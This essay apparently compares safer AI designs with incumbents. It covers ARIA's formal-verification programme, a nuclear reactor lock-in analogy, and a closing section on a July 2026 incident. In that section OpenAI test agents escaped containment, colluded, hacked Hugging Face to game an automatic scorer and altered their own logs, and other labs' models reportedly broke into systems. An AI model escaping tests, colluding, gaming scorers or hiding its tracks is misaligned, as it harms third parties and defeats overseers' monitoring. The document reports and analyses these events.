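The grid recovers a tenth of the difference by itself. The battery adds u, which is between −0.2 and 0.2 Hz, and changes in supply and demand add w, which in ordinary conditions is between −0.3 and 0.3 Hz. The model includes no probabilities within that range, so a proof has to hold for the worst possible sequence. If the battery were idle and w were 0.3 eleven times in a row, the frequency would rise above 62 Hz in less than two minutes.

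For the specification, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, suggests limiting the probability that a controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Here that becomes:

P(frequency leaves the safe range with the controller on, but would have stayed inside with the battery idle) ≤ 1 in 10,000 per year

The controller is a neural network with two artificial neurons. If x is above 1.2, it sets u = −0.25(x − 1.2). It does the reverse if x is below −1.2, and otherwise leaves the battery idle. The verifier calculates every output the network could give for the whole range of x from 1.6 to 2, rather than trying frequencies one by one. Over that range, x − 1.2 is between 0.4 and 0.8, so u is between −0.2 and −0.1. The next x is therefore at most 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 2. From anywhere below 1.6, the next x is at most 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.2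 + 0.3 = 1.94, even if the battery pushed the wrong way at full power. The same argument works in reverse for low frequencies. So a frequency that starts in the safe range stays there as long as w is within its limits. *Smart Grid Security* applies the same kind of range calculation to a larger network, trained to defend a grid against cyberattacks.

That leaves the rare cases where w exceeds its limits, perhaps because a large power station fails. Suppose that, under the model, the probability of such a case is no more than 1 in 1,000 per year, and that in at least nine out of ten of them the frequency would have left the safe range even if the battery had been idle. The probability that the controller causes harm is then at most 1 in 10,000 per year, which meets the specification.

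This requirement is stricter than asking whether the controller reduces risk overall. If the idle battery would have allowed a 2% chance of failure each year, the controller cuts the total to at most 0.1%. But a controller could do that and still cause failures that would not otherwise have happened, which the specification limits separately. Scientist AI's guardrail checks only the total risk, so the failures an answer prevents would offset the ones it causes.

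### What the proof takes for granted

The proof applies only to the grid as the equation describes it. If the real grid recovers 3% of the difference every ten seconds instead of the 10% in the equation, the proof would still be valid, but the next reading after 62 Hz could be 62.04 Hz, which is outside the safe range.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this kind of error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose each step lasts ten seconds and the model is wrong one time in a million. The formula then guarantees a 99.1% chance of a day without failure, but only a 4% chance of a year without failure, because a year contains about 3.15 million steps. The true chances may be higher, but the guarantee weakens with time, which is why Dalrymple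 and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again afterwards. That helps only if operators use each renewal to find and correct the model's errors.

The specification could also omit something important. This one covers only frequency, so a controller could satisfy it while overloading a transformer. And the proof holds only if the sensors are accurate and the computer runs the code correctly, but attackers have broken into formally verified systems through weaknesses in the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor that compares the world with the model while the system runs. They also want a simpler backup controller that can take over if the two diverge, because some controllers, such as a moving car's, can't simply be switched off.

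### Putting harm in a formula

Even the small grid example shows why Bengio doubts that anyone can express harm to people as a formula. Suppose the controller cuts off one neighbourhood in a storm to save the rest of the grid, and the whole grid would have failed otherwise. By the founding thesis's test, the controller harmed nobody, because that neighbourhood would have lost power anyway.

An appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines harm differently. Each outcome gets a score from 0 to 1, and each situation has a default score for what people could normally expect. An action causes harm if its outcome scores below the default and another action would have led to a better outcome. For example, a full supply might score 1, the loss of one neighbourhood 0.6 and total failure 0, with a default of 0.9. If discharging the battery could have kept everyone connected, cutting off the neighbourhood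 counts as harm. Dalrymple helped write both documents. Both definitions are precise, but they give opposite answers in this case. Choosing between them, or choosing the default, means deciding what people are owed.

A controller given a simpler measure to minimise, such as the number of customers without power, might cut off one hospital to spare two houses. Systems that are better at optimising are more likely to find such gaps between a measure and what people meant by it.

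Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a complete statement of everything people want). An ordinary-language description that a trained network interprets, as in Scientist AI, is at level 2. Even so, ARIA presents Bengio's research as closely aligned with the programme in *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024).

One answer to Bengio is to specify less. Engineers can write exact rules for a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain listed pathogens. Another is to write most of a specification in logic and use neural networks to recognise the concepts that people cannot define, such as an injured person. That makes more specifications possible, but the guarantee again depends on how well a network recognises those concepts. Exact rules seem to work well for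 machines with one job, but they work poorly for the general-purpose assistants that a safer alternative would have to replace.

### The trouble with modelling the world

The most detailed criticism is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has produced one for a complete engineered system in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not crash the Perseverance Mars lander's software. But in one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails, and the verification covered none of the rest.

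Biology is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, among other applications, an AI that would verify whether a genetic sequence is too dangerous to make. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and nobody could measure them all to give the simulation a starting point.

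A reader commented that Dickson's post argues against a much bigger claim than most supporters make, since a sequence can be checked against known pathogens without simulating a body. That is fair, but the narrower check would miss a new pathogen, which is the case that worries people most about advanced AI.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so outsiders can challenge them. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would need an accurate understanding of the world, so accurate models must be possible wherever AI is dangerous enough to worry about. The first point is persuasive, but the second is weaker because a system can do great damage with a rough understanding, whereas a guarantee has to account for everything that might go wrong.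 An AI's understanding might also take a form that no person could audit.

They would treat human behaviour like w in the grid example, listing what people might do and proving that the system is safe in every case. This works for the battery because engineers can put limits on w. No similar limit exists on what someone might do with a chatbot's answer, so a chatbot that had to be proved safe for every possible reader might be allowed to say almost nothing.

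Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing tool, made a related complaint in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argued that somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality, and he would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Size is another obstacle. The battery's controller has two neurons, but even a small language model has billions of adjustable numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Supporters can answer that they would verify a small controller, or each output before it takes effect, rather than the whole model. That makes the proof smaller, but a useful world model may still be very large.

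Dickson also asks how an outsider could know that a proof applies to the system actually in use. A customer using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether the company is running the system it verified. A regulator would have the same difficulty and would probably need continuous inspections as well as the proof.

### The plan to change how companies deploy AI

ARIA's programme tried to answer such doubts by demonstration. Its founding thesis listed three claims the programme aimed to disprove: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that training an AI to meet such a specification would cost too much, and that nobody would use the result. When the programme launched in April, The Next Web (2024) reported that ARIA wanted a working demonstration in one field, such as balancing an electricity grid.

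The product would be a "gatekeeper" that checked the limits within which an AI controller could act. Developers would adapt existing leading models to help experts write the world model and specification, to search for proofs, and to train the controller, which would be narrower than those models and easy to verify. ARIA set aside £18 million for one highly secure organisation to develop the machine learning. ARIA wanted secrecy because a method for making AI reliably follow any specification would also work for harmful ones.

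The larger aim was an international agreement, and Dalrymple used a simple calculation to argue that one was possible. Suppose countries or companies agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers for T years, until society can defend itself against dangerous AI. During that time they earn a share s of the profit that unrestricted AI would bring, and afterwards they earn all of it. If d is the value today of one pound T years from now, the share of the total value they keep is

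s(1 − d) + d

At an interest rate of 5.33%, ten years and a share of 16.9% give 66%. Dalrymple thought most people in 2024 expected something closer to thirty years and 3%, which gives only 23%. In the thesis's model, an agreement on those terms isn't worth having even if everybody joins. With ten years and 16.9%, each side does best by keeping the agreement if it expects the others to keep it. The programme was supposed to produce the evidence that would shift people's expectations to the ten-year terms.

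Grids were a sensible place to begin. *ARIA SAGEflex*, the page for a funded project on coordinating electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries, says grid operators are reluctant to adopt this kind of AI because it lacks safety guarantees. An operator bears the cost of its own blackouts, so it might buy such a guarantee, unlike most of the public benefits of AI safety. By April 2025 nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains.

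### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Dalrymple still described a secure facility for producing verified AI as the programme's central output, and expected the facility to outlast the programme. ARIA paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing bids for an £18 million competition, then cancelled it in November, close to the deadline.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. A special team to develop the necessary machine learning now seemed much less valuable, because ordinary models would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities. Dalrymple had told colleagues that ARIA would probably not choose any of the bidders, and the agency's technology chief suggested stopping at once.

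ARIA next dropped the second round of grid, supply-chain and other physical applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that the programme had allowed for the possibility that companies would not make the riskiest AI openly available, but they did. If the most powerful models had been available only through gatekeepers, customers would have had to accept the gatekeepers' restrictions. Once companies sold general-purpose agents to almost anyone, going through a gatekeeper was an extra burden.

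Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, took over as director. In her new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann calls timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and moves the £18 million to software tools for proof. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

One reason for the change was that ordinary models had improved. That justifies cancelling the special team but not abandoning the goal, because better models should have made a gatekeeper easier to build. The other was that the prospect of an agreement had faded while powerful agents were openly on sale, which removed the reason for anyone to adopt a gatekeeper. The programme therefore never tested whether a verified controller could run a grid better than existing methods, and its change of course leaves that question open. The change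 is evidence that a research programme planned over several years can lose its route to adoption before it produces results.

The applications work now focuses on cybersecurity. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes ARIA's offer of £20 million to teams that would use AI to prove critical software secure, working in eight-week sprints so they could adjust their goals as they went. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight projects. The software they aim to secure includes tools for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. On its funding page, also called *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA invites further proposals and promises to have a separate team attack each verified system.

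Software is easier to prove things about than a power grid or a human body, because a program is already a system of symbols. An earlier American military research programme set a precedent by putting formally verified software on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, where it withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. But the work of proving grew too quickly with the size of the software.

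### Better proofs, same assumptions

AI has changed that cost the most. In October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) and said an internal model had found the core algorithm without human input.

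AI systems can now find difficult proofs and write them in a form that a simple program can check. This matters more for guaranteed safe AI than the new algorithm, which does not itself make a neural network easy to verify, because the theorem concerns how running time grows as problems become very large. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues admitted that strong guarantees, even for fairly simple properties of software, required a lot of highly specialised labour. They hoped that AI would take over much of it, and that hope now looks well founded.

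But mathematicians had already agreed exactly what the 3-SAT conjecture meant, and nobody had to compare it with the physical world. A better prover would have finished the battery proof sooner, but the 10% recovery rate would still have come from engineers' measurements, and the limit of 1 in 10,000 from someone's decision about acceptable risk. Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specification and the assumptions, so part of the toolkit is meant to help people examine those. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also describes rigorous world models as still difficult to build.

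AI can also help with this work by drafting a model from spreadsheets and scientific papers, criticising a specification, or finding a case where two specifications disagree, as they did over the neighbourhood in the storm. Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would give major help with modelling only once it was superintelligent, if at all. That now seems too pessimistic about drafting, but it may still be right about the rest, because no checker can confirm that a model matches the world the way it can confirm a proof.

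### A toolkit for the companies it might have constrained

Even if the original plan had fully succeeded, it would have left the dominant training method in place, because the gatekeeper relied on models that companies had already trained. It would have replaced the practice of letting those models act directly in the world. The new plan changes neither the training method nor that practice.

ARIA intends to publish the toolkit as open-source software, and in the November 2025 interview Dalrymple expected leading AI companies to use it to train their models. Companies want hard new training tasks, and proving that a firewall is secure would be one. A model that writes ordinary code can earn its reward by passing the tests without solving the problem. To satisfy a proof checker, it must prove that the code is correct in every case, which is much harder to fake. Dalrymple called this a "win-win",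 because models that had learned to use the tools would make the tools more valuable.

If companies do this, it would be absorption. They would adopt the verifier, the part of guaranteed safe AI that improves their products, and leave out the rule that powerful AI may act only within verified limits. This could improve safety, since a clearer reward removes one of the problems Bengio sees in reinforcement learning, at least for tasks that people can specify exactly. But it would also make the dominant design harder to replace. In the earlier example, switching required an advantage of more than 35 in expected penalties. If the toolkit made the dominant design worth 5 more and reduced its expected penalty by 10, an advantage of 45 would shrink to 35, while the advantage needed would rise from 35 to 40.

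ARIA's influence on this may be small. Developers had already used reinforcement learning to train models on computer-checked proofs, so they might have taken the same direction without a British toolkit. The cybersecurity projects seem more likely to achieve something that would not have happened anyway. Software proved secure protects people from attacks by any AI, regardless of who built it or how they trained it, and most of those people will not pay for the proof.

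Ammann lists the toolkit's future after 2027 as an open question, including who will maintain it and set its standards. If AI companies become its main users, they will have the most reason to pay for that work, and could steer it towards proofs that improve their models rather than proofs that would limit what their models may do.

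## Nuclear accidents and the safer reactors that did not take over

Engineers have been proposing safer alternatives to the light-water reactor, the dominant type of nuclear reactor, for more than forty years, and three major accidents gave governments and power companies reasons to consider them. The light-water reactor's share of operating power reactors has grown anyway. In 1983 it was 212 out of 277, or 77% (Weinberg, Spiewak and colleagues, 1984, *The Second Nuclear Era*). It is now 353 out of 417, or 85%, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's table *In Operation & Suspended Operation Reactors*. Light-water reactors now make up 90% of the world's nuclear generating capacity. Their share of capacity in 1983 was probably above 77% too, since they were larger on average than other reactors.

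### From submarines to power stations

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to carry heat away from its uranium fuel. The water also slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium. The US Navy chose the design for submarines because it was simple and compact. A pressurised-water reactor, the most common kind, produces about 100 kilowatts per litre of core.

In *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argued that the Navy's work had given light water reactors a long lead by the time a civilian market appeared, and that other designs were ready only after light water reactors had become entrenched.

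Public money helped. In the years just after the war, the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about 20% of all federal research spending, according to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), and power reactors took about 40% of the Commission's research budget on average. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also protected reactor owners from much of the cost of an accident. The Department of Energy estimates that this protection was worth at least as much through 2005 as the Commission's whole budget for civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972, though the estimate is very uncertain. In the switching rule's terms, the law kept P_I low.

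Manufacturers then paid for experience themselves. In the 1960s they sold complete plants at fixed prices and, in Cowan's account, accepted losses in order to learn. One of these plants, Oyster Creek in New Jersey, cost its buyer about $348 per kilowatt in 1983 dollars. Orders rose quickly, and by 1978 American utilities had 202 reactors running, under construction or on order. Manufacturers enlarged their designs faster than they gained experience. General Electric's first large plant, which opened in 1960, produced 200 megawatts, and by 1966 the company was designing reactors of 1,060 megawatts. Utilities had already ordered hundreds of thousands of megawatts when cracked pipes and other faults came to light.

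Cowan makes a better case for how light-water reactors won than for the claim that a superior design lost. No rival design received comparable investment, so nobody knows how good any of them would have become. Weinberg and colleagues judged that all four reactor types on sale in 1984, including gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors, met the safety goal that American regulators had proposed.

### Heat after shutdown

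On 28 March 1979 a light-water reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted, although the chain reaction had already stopped. Reactor fuel still produces heat after shutdown because the radioactive fragments of split atoms keep decaying. This decay heat is about 6% of full power at first, 1% after an hour and 0.5% after a day. A compact core has little material to absorb it. If cooling fails in a 1,000-megawatt pressurised-water reactor, the water warms by about 30°C a minute, so backup systems have to start almost at once.

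Alvin Weinberg, who had helped invent the light-water reactor, looked with Irving Spiewak and others for designs that would rely on physics instead of backup equipment. He and Spiewak argued for such designs in *Inherently Safe Reactors and a Second Nuclear Era*, published in *Science* in 1984. Their favourite was PIUS, a Swedish proposal for a pressurised-water reactor inside a large pool of water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons. While the pumps ran, the balance of pressures would keep the pool water out of the core. If the pumps stopped, the water would flow in, end the chain reaction and cool the fuel. PIUS could also draw on the industry's experience with pressurised water, much as Scientist AI would draw on existing networks and data. A 100-megawatt prototype would have cost about $500 million, and nobody built one.

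Their other main candidate was a small gas-cooled reactor. In the German version, the pebble bed, the fuel is a heap of graphite balls 60 millimetres across. Each ball contains thousands of uranium grains coated in carbon and silicon carbide. The coatings trap radioactive material even at very high temperatures. Helium flows between the balls and carries their heat to a steam generator.

If the helium stops flowing, the core heats up. Hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons without splitting, so the chain reaction dies down. The decay heat spreads from ball to ball, then through the surrounding graphite and the steel vessel to the structure outside. The core loses heat faster as it gets hotter, and the decay heat keeps shrinking, so the temperature peaks and then falls without pumps or operators.

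A rough calculation shows why a light-water core cannot do the same. In a long cylinder that produces heat evenly, the steady temperature difference between centre and edge is

ΔT = qr² / 4k

where q is the heat produced per cubic metre, r is the radius and k is how well the core conducts heat. The German design produced 3 kilowatts per litre in a core about 3 metres wide. A day after shutdown, at 0.5% of full power, q is 15 kilowatts per cubic metre. If k is 20 watts per metre per degree, a plausible value for hot graphite balls, the centre is about 420°C hotter than the edge, which the coated fuel can survive. With a pressurised-water reactor's 100 kilowatts per litre, the same formula gives 14,000°C, so the fuel would melt long before it reached a steady temperature.

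The formula also implies that doubling the width of the core would quadruple the temperature difference. To keep this safety, a large power station therefore needs several small reactors, each with its own vessel and instruments, which adds expense. Weinberg and colleagues thought factory production might offset that expense but said that only a prototype could show whether it would.

### What the accidents changed

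American utilities placed their last orders for reactors of any kind in 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island, and cancelled 58 reactors between 1978 and 1983. Demand for electricity was growing by about 2% a year instead of the 7% they were used to. Plants due to open in the 1980s cost from $1,100 to more than $3,500 per kilowatt, compared with an average of $587 for those finished before 1981. Weinberg and colleagues blamed most of the increase on low productivity, high interest rates and delays, though they thought complicated safety systems had made the delays worse.

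Existing plants were worth repairing. Owners spent about $150 per kilowatt on changes, many of them mandatory, which was 4% to 14% of the price of a new reactor. Weinberg and colleagues estimated that changes made after the accident had cut the probability of a core melt by a factor of three to six. But in a survey of 11 utilities, some staff complained that adding more and more safety equipment made reactors harder to operate and might even make them less safe.

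The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was a Soviet design that used water for cooling but graphite to slow the neutrons. The accident drew new attention to safer designs, as in Time's *A Chernobyl-Proof Reactor?*, but owners of light-water reactors could fairly reply that theirs would not fail in the same way. Even the Chernobyl design stayed in use after Soviet engineers modified the remaining reactors, and the IAEA still lists seven water-cooled, graphite-moderated reactors in operation.

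Fukushima was harder to dismiss. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power for cooling at a Japanese plant, and three light-water cores melted. When Weinberg and colleagues judged existing reactors safe, they excluded earthquakes above a certain size, though they warned that such events might matter over a long enough period. A pebble-bed reactor should also withstand a loss of power for cooling. Yet the main response was to use less nuclear power. World output fell sharply in 2011 and 2012, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026 Full Document* (2026), and Germany later closed all its reactors. GRS, a German reactor-safety organisation, reports that 19 Japanese reactors remain in long-term outage. None of the three accidents led to a law requiring a different kind of reactor, although an oil spill in 1989 led to one requiring a different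 kind of tanker.

Meanwhile, manufacturers built passive cooling into new light-water reactors. Westinghouse's AP1000 has water tanks above the core, so gravity and natural circulation can cool the reactor for three days without pumps or operators. China builds its own version. The director of the Haiyang project expects it to become the largest nuclear site that uses only passive pressurised-water reactors (Global Times, *Phase III of Haiyang Nuclear Power Complex starts construction*). A smaller boiling-water reactor under construction at Darlington in Canada also circulates its cooling water without pumps. The dominant design thus absorbed part of the safety advantage that the pebble bed's designers wanted. Operators have days instead of minutes to respond, but they still have to refill the tanks eventually.

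### China's pebble-bed plant

The pebble bed's physics had a good record before China built a commercial plant. Krüger, Bergerfurth and colleagues (1991) described tests in which operators of a small German reactor simulated a loss of coolant without emergency cooling. That reactor's larger successor closed in 1989 for technical, safety and economic reasons, after the equivalent of 423 days at full power, according to GRS's *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*. Germany never built the smaller modular version that Weinberg and Spiewak admired. South Africa effectively gave up its own programme in 2009, according to Engineering News' *A pebble bed modular reactor nuclear power plant reaches full power*.

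Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing persisted, and their 10-megawatt test reactor reached full power in 2003. Construction of a demonstration plant, the HTR-PM, began at Shidao Bay in December 2012. The plant has two reactors driving one turbine, and it entered commercial operation in December 2023.

In August and September of that year, operators tested the reactors one at a time, each running at 200 megawatts of heat, as Modern Power Systems reported. They switched off the power supply and isolated the steam generators, so neither the helium blowers nor the usual cooling circuit could remove heat. Both reactors cooled down by themselves. This was the first such demonstration at commercial scale, according to the researchers' 2024 article in *Joule*, described in Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*.

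The result is impressive but narrower than "inherently safe" suggests. The tests showed that decay heat escapes without active cooling. They did not show that the chain reaction stops without the shutdown rods, because the rods dropped into the core during the tests. The reactors were also running below their design output of 250 megawatts of heat. GRS adds that water leaking from a steam generator could speed up the chain reaction, and that air or water could corrode the graphite. Designers have precautions against both, but GRS prefers to describe the reactor as having some inherently safe characteristics.

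So far the HTR-PM has been an unreliable power station. The World Nuclear Association's *Shidao Bay 1* lists the plant's net capacity as 150 megawatts, below the 200 it was designed for. The plant produced 15.6% of what it could have at 150 megawatts in 2024, and 43.8% in 2025. The world average for reactors in 2025 was 83.7%. The first plant of a new design often performs badly, and this one has improved a lot, but a utility that mainly wants electricity would not choose a reactor with this record over a light-water reactor.

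China is nevertheless building a bigger pebble-bed reactor. World Nuclear News' *Construction of Chinese HTGR begins* (6 November 2026) reported the first concrete for a gas-cooled reactor at Xuwei, on the east coast. The design, the HTR-PM600, connects six small reactors to one turbine. It will stand beside two much larger light-water reactors and further heat the steam they produce for a petrochemical complex, according to Xinhua's *Nuclear power plant in east China to provide green solution for*. Its helium reaches about 750°C, while the water in a light-water reactor stays below 330°C. The project therefore uses the pebble bed for its heat, as a complement to the dominant light-water design.

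Other advanced reactors remain rare. In December 2025, 57 of the 62 reactors under construction were light-water reactors, accounting for 96% of the capacity being built, according to the IAEA's *Under Construction Reactors*. Four of the other five were fast reactors, which do not slow their neutrons and can produce new fuel from uranium that other reactors barely use. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, supports newer designs but tells governments that repeating proven ones is the fastest way to expand nuclear power.

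### Why the incumbent survived, and what carries over to AI

Safer reactors may have failed to take over because no alternative was ready, demand collapsed, regulators had written their rules for light-water reactors, or owners could make existing reactors safer. All four conditions held in the United States after 1979, so their effects are hard to separate.

China is a better case for telling these explanations apart, because its demand for electricity is growing, its government paid for the alternative, and its regulator approved it. Yet of the six Chinese reactor projects that started construction between May and November 2026 in the World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database*, five are light-water and only the one at Xuwei is not. Falling demand and unsuitable rules therefore cannot be the whole explanation. A simpler explanation is that light-water reactors work reliably, have decades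 of experience behind them and now come with passive cooling, while the alternative has yet to be proven as a power station.

In 1979 a utility that wanted a safer reactor could not buy one, and a company that wanted to replace its AI agents after an accident tomorrow would have no ready alternative either. But AI developers can test an idea faster, because training a model takes months, whereas the HTR-PM took eleven years from the start of construction to commercial operation. That makes research before an accident more valuable, since a few years of work could bring an alternative close to ready.

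Adding guardrails to an AI model, like adding safety equipment to an old reactor, costs much less than starting again. But the benefits are harder to measure in AI. In 1975 an American government study estimated that a pressurised-water reactor would suffer a core melt about once in 15,000 years of operation, give or take a factor of five. Critics thought the true rate might be ten times higher, but they had a number whose assumptions they could dispute. Nobody has a comparable figure for a leading AI model, so buyers could accept a guardrail without knowing how much danger remains. Unlike the decay heat that a reactor's cooling system must remove, a capable agent might also search for weaknesses in its guardrail.

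Licensing is a weaker parallel for now, because AI has no long-established body of design rules. Nuclear rules about core melts and airtight containment buildings do not suit a reactor whose fuel is supposed to keep its radioactive material inside tiny coated grains. GRS describes international work to write suitable rules, and German regulators had adapted by allowing ordinary commercial equipment in parts of the proposed modular plant. A similar mismatch could develop in AI. For example, a mandatory test of how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests would be of little use for assessing a predictor that returns only probabilities.

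The comparison with nuclear power fails when it comes to demand. Utilities that lost confidence in nuclear power could burn coal and sell the same electricity, but a company that depends on advanced AI has no such close substitute. After an accident, AI customers are therefore more likely to still want the product and to consider a safer version. AI developers also replace their models every year or so, which would give a new AI design many more chances to enter the market than a new reactor design. The average reactor is 33 years old, and Weinberg (2003), in *New Life for Nuclear Power*, was struck by how much longer reactors were lasting.

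But growth also funds the dominant design, and a company with rising sales has little reason to risk another method. China's demand for reactors has grown quickly as well, and light-water reactors have met nearly all of it.

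## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and the response

In July 2026, without being told to, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which stores AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI later called this a "warning shot", meaning an incident short of catastrophe that shows a danger clearly enough to change what people do. The incident is the clearest test so far of whether such events create demand for a different AI design. OpenAI added safeguards and slowed some of its training, and more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked for a way to slow the whole field. Two months later, an alternative design won a large public grant, but one of the governments behind it had already promised support in February, before the incident.

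The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and each was supposed to work alone. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups that OpenAI asked to investigate, found that 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). About 700 of them joined the attack, though earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. The agents could already produce correct answers without solving the problems, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could pass those answers off as honest. OpenAI found out that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly reported the break-in.

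### Repairs to the existing design

OpenAI described its response in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some measures change how it trains its models, and the rest add safeguards around them or change the timetable.

| Measure | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely | Training rewards |
| Train models to distrust unauthorised instructions and keep to their permissions on long tasks | Training exercises |
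| Isolate test environments more strictly and restrict internet access | Safeguards |
| Monitor all training and testing in which the more capable models use tools | Safeguards |
| Set clearer rules for who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run | Management |
| Delay training runs, and slow the growth of capabilities when safeguards fall behind | Timetable |

Even the first two measures, which might remove much of the danger, keep the dominant design's two-stage method and change only what it rewards.

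To make the repairs, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Automatic detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine what the agent did and why. If staff receive a serious alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

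OpenAI took these measures partly because of the incident, but also because it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and its existing safety policy called for tighter security in that case. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after announcing the slowdown. The pause delayed OpenAI's research but did not keep a more capable model off the market for long.

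Monitoring also has a known weakness in that much of it depends on reading an agent's chain of thought. OpenAI officials acknowledged open questions about how well that works, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. Some early research suggests that a model can plan to break a rule without writing the plan down. In July the agents also put a lot of work into altering the logs of their own actions. They were trying to deceive the scorer, but investigators may have to rely on the same logs.

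### Similar incidents elsewhere

Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and on 30 July reported three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. It found a fourth in August, among records the first search had missed. All four happened in tests built by the same outside firm, which told the models they had no internet access when, because of a setup mistake, they did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of 481 million records. A first pass selected 9.2 million for closer review, which found nothing else as serious. This is some evidence that such break-ins are rare, though Anthropic relied on Claude for the review.

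Faulty setups don't explain every case. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test in which testers had deliberately given it internet access. CNN reported the same month that a Meta model hacked another company during testing, and in September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini hacked three companies.

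Researchers already knew that agents could behave this way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had published a report in May on 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what they had done. Only the July break-in, which had a named company as its victim, led OpenAI to stop training for two weeks.

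### Whether the training is to blame

In September, Bengio blamed these incidents on the principles used to train the models. Cooperation between agents fits that explanation, because agents with overlapping goals each do better by sharing what they find, so seeking reward can lead them to work together without being asked. Bengio expects such incidents to become more severe as models become more capable, unless developers change those principles.

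OpenAI's findings support part of this. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common during training. OpenAI believes this came from exercises that taught agents to work in teams. The agents also rarely gave up. An agent that earns reward only by finishing has little reason to stop when a task is impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

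The same investigation also supports the opposite view, that developers can fix the training and the safeguards. OpenAI had run the test without many of the protections in its products. When it later added ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test fell by a factor of more than 100. If OpenAI's current monitors had been running, they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, one team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much that mattered.

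OpenAI's management may share the blame for the incident. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI companies, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its tests properly. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to go as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. If the report is right, a more careful company using the same design might have avoided the incident.

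Even a hundredfold reduction leaves some risk. If one run in 100 would have led to an attack before the reduction, one in 10,000 would after it, or about 100 attacks in a million runs. OpenAI also measured the reduction on the test that had just gone wrong, so the result is weaker evidence about situations nobody has thought to test.

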